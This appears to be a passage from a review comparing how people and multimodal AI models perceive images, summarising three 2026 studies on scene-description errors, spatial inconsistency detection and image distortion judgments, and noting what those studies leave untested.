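*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared people's descriptions of scenes with those of models spanning a decade. Older models often missed objects, misidentified them or invented them. As models became more accurate, most of the visible differences from people's descriptions disappeared. Only one type of error remained significant for recent multimodal models, which suggests that these models sometimes rely on different parts of the image than people do.

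People and models still differ on harder questions. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), both had to find the object that did not fit the three-dimensional layout of a scene. They often failed on the same questions but rarely chose the same wrong answer. The models' accuracy also varied widely between types of object, while people's accuracy was about the same for every type. The shared failures may therefore reflect questions that are hard for any observer rather than a similar way of perceiving the scene.

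*DistortBench* (2026) found a closer resemblance between people and models when it asked them to name the type and severity of an image distortion. Both were worse at judging severity than type, with people averaging 69.9% for severity and 83.6% for type. People and models could still disagree about individual images, since this result only shows that both find severity harder to judge.

All three studies appeared between April and July 2026, so they do not cover models released later in the year. They also do not test where the models' category boundaries lie. An experiment like Reznik and colleagues' could test this, because their search needs only a model's scores or probabilities, not its weights.
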